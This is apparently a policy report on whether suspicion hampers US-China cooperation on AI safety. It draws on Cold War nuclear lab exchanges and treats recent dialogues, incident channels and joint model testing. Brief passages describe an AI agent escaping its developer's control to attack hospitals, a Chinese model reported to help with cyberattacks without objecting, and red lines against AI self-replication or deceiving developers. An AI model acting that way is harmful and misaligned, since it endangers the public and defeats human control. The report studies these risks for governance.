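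The informant's documents reached the CIA two years before the joint projects began, so the projects cannot have been their source. The earlier visits are harder to rule out, though Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The Jeremiah panel asked for a separate study of laboratory contacts that would consider both their value for safety and the risk to secrets. Congress and the agencies discouraged contact anyway, and China broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

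Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, when relations between the two governments were good. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded too many people otherwise. Qian refused to compromise because the report had also embarrassed China's weapons scientists, whose relatives seemed to believe they had merely copied American work. The laboratories never resumed the exchange in its old form.

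Some contact survived by other routes. American laboratories worked with China's civilian nuclear institutes and, before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, helped improve protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that brought together nuclear experts from both countries between 2014 and 2020. Official engagement on nuclear security has since lapsed again, but NTI, an American non-profit, held an expert dialogue near Beijing in July 2026 (NTI, 2026). Hecker cites a review which found that similar dialogues improved understanding but did not lead to lasting changes in policy.

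### Wen Ho Lee and Qian Xuesen

In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on computer codes used to simulate weapons. That December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secret information but did not charge him with giving anything to China.

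Prosecutors nevertheless told the court that releasing Lee could upset the nuclear balance, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted some of his testimony had been wrong. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counter-intelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had focused on Lee largely because of his ethnicity. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him for the way the government had held him and said its leaders had "embarrassed our entire nation". The newspaper later acknowledged shortcomings in its coverage. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

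Lee had copied large amounts of secret weapons data to an unsecured computer, and Hecker thinks "mishandling" is too mild a word for such serious violations. The laboratory had good reason to dismiss him. But the violations did not prove that he worked for China, and a scientist of another origin might well have faced a security inquiry without becoming the main suspect in an espionage case.

An earlier case did more direct harm to American interests. Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* recounts how scientists could lose their security clearances over their politics during the anti-communist campaigns after the Second World War. Qian Xuesen was a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had advised the US military. In 1950 officials withdrew his clearance because they believed he had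 been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he decided to leave for China, they detained him for about two weeks and then kept him in the country under surveillance for five years. He left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called the country's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since it also had Soviet help in the 1950s. But he sped up the work, and officials never proved the charge against him. His case also shows a weakness in the averages from the years after 2018, which give every departing scientist about the same weight, even though losing one person like Qian can harm a country more than losing hundreds of others.

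### How far the comparison with AI goes

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call Cold War cooperation on verification instructive for AI, though not completely analogous. One large difference is ownership. The US government owned Los Alamos, so the State Department could open the Chinese exchange and decide its subjects by letter. Private companies build the leading American AI models. The government can permit them to meet Chinese engineers, but they have commercial reasons to keep their methods from any competitor, American or Chinese.

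AI also changes much faster. The 150-kiloton limit stayed the same from 1974 to 1990, so negotiators had time to argue about how to measure explosions against it. Developers now replace their best models within months, and a joint test could be out of date before diplomats had approved it. Agreeing on what to measure would also be harder, because AI researchers have no unit of danger comparable to the kiloton, which physicists on both sides understood.

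Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons, where a coded lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND points out that safety researchers study how AI models work internally to detect problems, but that this research has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which Chinese developers short of chips would welcome. A safer model is also easier to put into military use. Americans had a similar worry about Pakistan's locks, so the difference is one of degree. But the United States led China in nuclear weapons by decades, while RAND thinks a lead of only months in AI might matter.

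RAND therefore suggests that it is safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The nuclear record only partly supports this advice. The 1988 experiment was highly technical, and it helped settle a question that years of diplomacy had not. It worked because both governments wanted an answer to the same narrow question and could get it without exposing their weapons to inspection.

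AI researchers have an easier task in one respect. The Americans had to travel to Kazakhstan to get their first direct data on Soviet yields, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without traveling. American researchers can also discuss the model with its developers without either side needing access to a secret site.

Ding's distinction can also be applied to AI safety. A developer can explain in a published paper why others should test for a certain danger, much as McNaughton explained the purpose of the locks in a speech. Finding out why two laboratories get different results from the same test is more like fitting an advanced lock, because the answer may lie in unpublished details. If Ding is right, researchers will do this better if they already know each other. The American and Soviet weapons scientists who first met in 1988 had four years to get to know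 each other before their laboratories began regular exchanges.

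## Has suspicion held back the US–China talks on AI risk?

The American and Chinese governments met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026. Since then they have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, the two countries' leaders have also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions. Neither government has published rules for carrying out either agreement.

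Suspicion is a poor explanation for the long gap in the talks, because the governments started talking again in the same months that American agencies tightened the rules on research contact and accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Trade relations and a new fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks explain the timing better. Suspicion probably has more effect on what officials will tell each other once they meet, and on whether scientists can help them.

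### From Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the Americans. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

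The two sides wanted to discuss different things, which probably mattered more than the mismatch that commentators have often blamed, between a US team of technology specialists and a Chinese team led by a diplomat. Yang, the diplomat, had brought officials from the science ministry and other technical agencies.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, and the two countries spent much of 2025 in a tariff war. They suspended part of it in October 2025.

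In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Worry about AI then grew in both countries, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In May, at their summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By July the governments had released few details about the talks.

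The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

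The two governments had agreed to an AI dialogue by the end of that week, when Xi finished a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the same two things but called the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The International Business Times compared the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They are nearly identical, except that the Americans promised another exchange "by" November and the Chinese promised one "in" November. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree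 to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole.

| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreement to hold new talks |
| 20–23 September 2026 | New York and Washington | First exchange led by Bessent and He |
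| 25–26 September 2026 | Washington | Continuing dialogue and incident channel announced |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, people must be involved in major military actions |

### The round due in November

China's Commerce Ministry said after the Washington summit that the AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge. It counted the September exchange as the first round and said the next would take place before the end of November. The new arrangement seems to have confused some people. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry, which had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported.

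The fullest description of what China wanted from the November round is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left specific problems for November. The commentary proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It proposes that they then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens if a government fails to report one. It also calls for more countries to have a voice.

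Bessent described a similar but shorter agenda in a New York speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep those models under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose common limits on what companies may build. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

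Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

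That would go further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions only Xi's general call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Much depends on how the two sides define "major" and "involved", since even an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in an afternoon is involved in some sense.

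It is unclear whether the November round took place, as neither government appears to have announced one by early December. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round as planned for that month. Bessent attended the Shenzhen meeting and had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count their conversations there as the round. If so, they have not said who took part or whether anyone discussed the incident channel. They may instead have met quietly at the end of the month or missed their deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

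### Would either side believe an alert?

Even a channel for reporting AI incidents seems to require some trust. Both countries want to know when a dangerous model is loose, but the government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it.

Suppose that an AI agent built in China starts breaking into the computers of American hospitals. Officials in Washington think at first that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Beijing then sends an alert saying that the agent has escaped its developer's control. A government in that position would send such an alert, say, 90 percent of the time. But a government that had ordered the attack might send the same alert 60 percent of the time as cover. The numbers are invented. The odds of an accident are then

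odds after the alert = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

or a 60 percent chance, compared with 50 percent before. The hospitals can still use the warning to protect themselves, but it hardly helps Washington decide whether to retaliate.

Beijing could attach records of what the agent did and let American engineers check them. If an honest government is nine times as likely as a guilty one to produce records that pass the check, the odds of an accident rise to 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. The channel would become much more useful, but Beijing would have to reveal something about how a Chinese company's model works, and both governments would have to let their engineers speak to each other.

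Suspicion also discourages each government from reporting AI accidents to the other. A report gives the rival evidence that the reporting country's companies are careless, and the rival might respond with sanctions. A company might also hide an incident from its own government. Clear rules about what to report would help with both problems, because a report that follows a rule looks less like an admission of carelessness.

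The two countries' military channels show that one side may refuse to talk even when a channel exists. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Nobody has tested the AI channel in a similar situation.

### Expert dialogues in the meantime

Scientists kept meeting during the two years when officials did not. The best-known expert dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Participants called on AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level.

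The group's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the two Chinese guests on Senator Sanders's panel two years later, both signed it.

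In Venice that September, participants wanted each country to set up an authority to detect and handle AI incidents, and those authorities to plan together for the worst ones. They also asked developers to show that their models were safe and governments to fund research on how to verify such claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group again asked developers for evidence of safety and called for red lines that others could check.

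These statements show that prominent scientists from both countries can agree on fairly specific proposals. The red lines were harder to write than a general appeal for safe AI, because someone could point to a particular model that crossed them. But neither government has clearly adopted any of the group's proposals. The 2026 incident channel resembles part of the Venice statement, and the participants may have helped make the idea familiar, but officials could also have taken it from the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

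A second dialogue has lasted longer. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security. In 2024 they published a modest glossary of AI terms in both languages. A glossary like this could help negotiators who cannot agree on what "loss of control" means. The participants had also discussed AI and nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi reached their agreement in Lima, but this does not prove that they influenced it. In October 2026, after the official talks had resumed, Brookings held a discussion on practical steps for them, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

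Experts also met at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026. Fudan and the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings are now both on one of the Pentagon's lists. Americans may still attend meetings with either, but co-writing a paper with someone they met there could complicate a later application for a Pentagon grant.

The main benefit of these dialogues may be that people in both capitals know whom to call. This is hard to demonstrate, as it was for the nuclear dialogues. Expecting more from the AI dialogues would be unfair, because for most of their existence there were no official talks to influence.

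### What held the talks back?

Suspicion does not seem to have decided whether the two governments talked. The talks lapsed after one round in 2024 and resumed in 2026, when suspicion was at least as strong. The NSF's ban and the accusations of large-scale copying both came that year. In November 2026 Bessent praised the agreement on military AI and, in the same interview, called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". These positions may be consistent, since governments have more reason to talk about a danger if they think the other side might cause it.

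One could still argue that the talks would have gone much further without suspicion, though this is hard to test because there is no friendlier pair of AI powers to compare them with. The Geneva meeting offers the argument some support, because both delegations spent part of a rare day together making accusations. But those accusations were about what the other government was doing, not about the loyalty of the people in the room.

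A lack of suitable agencies explains some of the missing detail. In May 2024 the American government's AI Safety Institute was only months old, and China had no equivalent. China has since created the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is a network of existing institutes and universities, not a government department. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade lead the dialogue. They have the authority to make a deal, but neither runs an organisation that tests AI models, and Stanciuc names no AI specialist among those at the New York meeting.

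The two governments moved faster on trade. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade and also agreed to discuss AI. By September, Greer said that the board was operational, but the AI channel still had no public rules in late November. The comparison is a little unfair, because both countries already employed many people who knew how to negotiate tariffs, while few officials anywhere know how to classify an AI accident. Still, it suggests that the lack of agencies is partly a matter of priorities.

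Bargaining over trade best fits the timing of the talks, which lapsed before the tariff war and resumed after the truce. The Commerce Ministry listed the AI dialogue seventh among the ten results of the September consultations, between financial services and the extension of the truce. Linking the AI talks to trade guarantees AI some attention from powerful people, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks. The current truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

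Disputes over chips seem to have done less damage to the talks than one might expect. China has long wanted to revisit American export controls, but Greer said the New York talks excluded them. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump three days later. China may be withholding cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on chips, but nothing in its public statements shows this.

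The last explanation is that the two governments want different things. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump told reporters that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters. A government that puts winning the race first will not accept limits that slow its own companies, however much it trusts the other side. China is behind, so its government has more to gain from common rules and from a wider forum where other countries might support it.

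This explains the results better than suspicion does. Both governments have accepted promises that require little of them, such as sending warnings and keeping people involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to anything that would delay the release of a model. If suspicion were the main obstacle, they would probably be negotiating limits and arguing about how to verify them, as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear tests, but they do not seem to have reached that stage.

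Interests can change, however. The Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for AI safety talks in 2025. It agreed to them a month after the release of Mythos, which gave both countries a more concrete reason to fear AI-assisted cyberattacks. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise such attacks in September and to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The trade truce was already in place when the administration agreed to the talks. The truce and the fear of cyberattacks probably both mattered, but it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

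### Who benefits from talking?

Critics of the talks think they mainly serve Beijing. China is behind in AI, so anything that slows both countries helps it catch up. Its negotiators can use the meetings to ask for chips, and an exchange on testing methods could teach Chinese developers how to improve their models. Critics also expect American companies to keep promises that Chinese ones will ignore, since an American newspaper or court could expose a violation more easily than a Chinese one.

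The worry about unequal compliance is the most serious of these, and it is a good reason to reject limits that nobody can check. It is a weaker objection to what the governments have actually agreed. The United States has not given up any lead by promising to send and receive warnings. It also kept export controls out of the New York talks and tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit, so China has not obviously obtained chips in return for discussing safety. The exchange on testing is riskier, but how risky depends on whether officials describe their procedures or hand over the tests themselves.

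Some former American officials think the talks mainly help Washington. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She thinks officials who stay away lose the chance to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. Chow's article presents this view as shared among former officials who worked on China. Chu's opinion deserves some weight because her job was to keep sensitive technology out of Chinese hands.

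But Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official who read it would conclude that the talks are a form of intelligence gathering. That conclusion would most endanger Chinese scientists who speak frankly at such meetings, because China's anti-espionage law is so vague. Both governments do learn from talks, but officials who want scientists to take part would do better to stress the shared danger.

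### What leaders can and cannot change

Trump and Xi turned an American proposal into a joint announcement within a week, which shows that leaders can get officials to work together despite suspicion. But universities and funding agencies have received no comparable instruction. The White House announcement did not exempt AI safety from the NSF's planned ban, and a bill that would extend such limits to every agency is still before Congress. Scientists who want to cooperate on AI safety still have to ask their university's lawyers whether they may.

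China's rules are moving in the same direction. The commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their list of controlled exports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say they want to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, while allowing normal international exchanges. That aim is reasonable and similar to that of American controls. But a Chinese engineer who wanted to share a safety method would have to work out whether it counted as one of the 23 technologies, and might decide not to share it rather than ask.

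Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first, build trust and let others follow. California is home to several leading American AI companies, so its laws can influence what they disclose about safety. The state cannot change the federal rules on grants, visas and export controls that scientists worry about.

Working scientists can overcome suspicion only up to a point. The people who signed the red lines in Beijing were mostly famous or senior, and several, including Bengio, do not live in the United States. A postdoctoral researcher on a visa has more to lose and would get less credit for signing. Even famous scientists can only make recommendations. They cannot order a company to open its records after an accident or promise a Chinese colleague that nobody will question him when he gets home.

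Engineers could therefore use an incident channel only if the two governments named them and gave them written permission, much as the State Department approved the nuclear laboratories' contacts by letter in 1994.

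## What joint work on evaluations and standards can survive suspicion?

American and Chinese researchers could cooperate most safely by agreeing on how to test AI models, running the tests separately and comparing results. Neither side would have to show the other its secret test questions or unreleased models, and most of the shared material could be public from the start. Building computer systems together or exchanging dangerous test questions would be much riskier, and few scientists would attempt either without written permission from their governments.

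The two countries' documents agree most closely on everyday matters such as reliability, which are the safest subjects for joint work. Experts care more about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but tests for that are among the hardest to share.

### What each kind of work could give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses the risks of cooperating on four kinds of technical work. Yoshua Bengio and researchers at RAND were among its authors. The paper considers whether joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets unrelated to AI, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

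| Risk | Protocols | Verification | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Help for the rival in particular | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposure of other secrets | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| A chance to do damage | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

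Protocols are written procedures that mostly record what both sides already know. One example would be a shared definition of an "AI incident", which the new incident channel between the two governments needs. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own industries. Chinese officials, for example, have required foreign companies in China to follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had promoted. Bucknall and colleagues, however, consider such misuse the exception.

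Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The two sides can limit what a check reveals by agreeing in advance what inspectors may look at. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice its security systems. A partner who helped build the checking tool might also hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

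Evaluations are riskier because testers have to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. Tests for weapons knowledge also require specialists with sensitive knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues see tests for false or biased answers as an easier place to start because they don't require such specialists.

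These ratings are the judgement of informed people, not measurements of actual leaks. The group did not try to estimate the benefits. Protocols are rated safe on every count partly because a written procedure has no effect until somebody follows it.

The same paper contains one of the few counts of AI safety papers. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and was still ahead in 2022, although most American papers had no foreign author. Co-authorship on AI safety therefore outlasted the China Initiative. The count does not show how much more co-authorship there would have been without the initiative, and it ends before the newest funding rules.

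### Where the two countries already agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in documents that governments and companies had written for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two of them then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

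| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, failure in unusual conditions, decisions nobody can explain | Evaluations, simulated attacks, outside audits, registration of models, labelling of AI-made content |
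| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data and computing power, pilot schemes |

The researchers recommend different forums for different topics. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would handle the safety of ordinary commercial products, including reliability and resistance to attack. An industry coalition that already develops labels for AI-made images and text would bring in Chinese companies. Expert dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI.

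The American half of the evidence is dated because it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that they did not formally measure how consistently different researchers applied the labels.

Chinese and American institutions can also agree on a text but mean different things by it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models for answers about hazardous chemicals. In the version that Siddiqui and colleagues examined, CAICT classed such answers as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than an internet search would. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons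 in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel published a small survey in the newsletter ChinaTalk on what official talks could achieve. The respondents were seven former US officials with experience of talks with China and six people from expert dialogues or AI safety work. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance of real progress, and on value in reducing serious risks.

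Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about achieving it. The only two topics they rated above 50 percent for feasibility were nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, threats from non-state groups, and nuclear risk.

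Thirteen people whom Kimmel knew or reached through referrals can't represent the whole field, and they included no Chinese officials, whose opinion of feasibility matters just as much. Still, the former officials had reasons to be pessimistic. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel considered the promise unenforceable because neither side would accept the other as the judge of anyone's intent. A joint test has an advantage here because two teams can compare scores without agreeing on anyone's motives.

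### Who could run the tests

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that recently changed its name again. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses "adversary" systems for back doors and foreign influence, and works to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Its staff have the right skills and official backing, but a Chinese institute could reasonably wonder whether it was helping a partner or a competitor.

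CAISI already tests Chinese models without Chinese help. In 2025 it found several DeepSeek models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of one from only four months earlier. CAISI has also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with cyberattacks without objecting.

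Chinese testers could also explain why a safeguard failed, and perhaps persuade the developer to fix it before the next release. A Chinese company would probably take a bad result more seriously from a Chinese institute than from an American centre that classes the company's products as adversary systems.

China has no single equivalent of the American centre. The China AI Safety and Development Association can speak for a network of institutes, but the testers work for its members and for bodies such as CAICT. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading Chinese and foreign models. Because expertise is spread across several organisations, Americans could choose a partner that is not on a restricted-party list. But an independent organisation like Concordia may be unable to promise what the Chinese government will do with a result.

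The most developed system for joint testing does not include China. The international network of AI safety institutes had ten founding members in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions. In an early exercise, members used testing software developed in Britain and Singapore. The British software, Inspect, is free to download, so a Chinese team could run tests in the same format without joining the network or contacting its members.

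American and Chinese experts already meet in international standards bodies, including an AI committee run jointly by ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards. This route is promising for product safety and has a useful legal precedent. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration wrote exemptions to let American companies work with Chinese organisations on standards. Officials had evidently concluded that staying away would do more to reduce American companies' influence than to protect secrets. International standards usually take years, though, so they suit settled questions, such as how to report a test, better than the dangers of a newly released model.

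### Testing a model for help with biological weapons

Suppose the American centre and a Chinese institute both want to know whether a new open-weight Chinese model would help someone build a biological weapon. This is a hard case, since the former officials in Kimmel's survey did not rate the subject above 50 percent for feasibility. Using an open-weight model makes it somewhat easier, because each team can download the same file and run it on its own computers. Neither team needs access to the developer's systems, and the developer never sees the questions. To make the exercise fair, the teams could also test an American open-weight model.

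**Agreeing a protocol.** The teams would have to settle which version of the model to use, how many attempts it gets at each question, whether it can search the internet and how to grade its answers. They would also have to agree on what they are measuring. American researchers often measure uplift, which is

uplift = people's score with the model − people's score without it

If volunteers score 40 out of 100 on a harmless stand-in task with a search engine, and 55 when they also use the model, the uplift is 15 points. A content test of the kind CAICT used would not measure this difference. A model that recites textbook facts about a disease might fail it without giving any uplift, while a model that refuses every alarming question might pass it and still give considerable uplift by helping a user correct mistakes in the laboratory.

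Little could leak at this step except techniques for getting a model's best performance. The most likely obstacle is over-compliance, because a university lawyer may not know whether a video call about methods counts as collaboration. The teams could reduce both problems by starting from published documents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on a draft guide, and a newer draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. If a Chinese institute sent in comments, there would be a public record of what it said.

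Test questions need to stay secret because leaked questions can help criminals, and because a developer can train a model on them to raise its score, which makes them useless as a test. The state may forbid researchers from having any contact with foreign colleagues over these questions. American secrecy and export rules can cover unpublished details about dangerous pathogens, and China's anti-espionage law is so vague that Chinese researchers could not be sure what they were allowed to share. An individual who sent a file of questions abroad would also be an obvious target for investigators.

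The teams should therefore keep their questions private from each other. Each could write its own set and, before testing, send the other a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single word would produce a different code, but nobody could practically work out the questions from the code. If a dispute arose later, an inspector both sides accepted could use the fingerprint to confirm that a team had not changed its questions after seeing the results, though the fingerprint would not show that the questions were good.

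Closed models, which only the developer can run, would need a more elaborate arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of sealed computing environments in which one party runs its questions on another party's model and neither sees the other's material. NIST's centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that has worked on such systems. These systems might eventually allow tests of unreleased models, but both governments would first have to trust the hardware.

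When each country's team runs the tests separately, almost nothing crosses a border, and American testers already do their half. The pressure is mainly on the Chinese testers, who might prefer not to discover that a successful Chinese company has released a dangerous model. American testers could face a milder version of this pressure when testing an American model. If each government instructed its team to run the tests, the testers would hold back less, because awkward findings would be part of their job.

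**Exchanging the scores.** Suppose that each team asks 200 questions and that the model answers 62 percent of the American ones correctly and 50 percent of the Chinese ones. Each score has some random error, so the teams would calculate

standard error of the difference = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The 12-point gap is about 2.4 times as large as this, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. But the American questions might have been easier, or one team might have set up the model badly. To narrow down the cause without revealing any dangerous questions, both teams could also run the model on 200 harmless biology questions that they had published beforehand. If the model scored 70 percent for both teams, the set-ups would probably match, and the gap would come from the secret questions or their grading.

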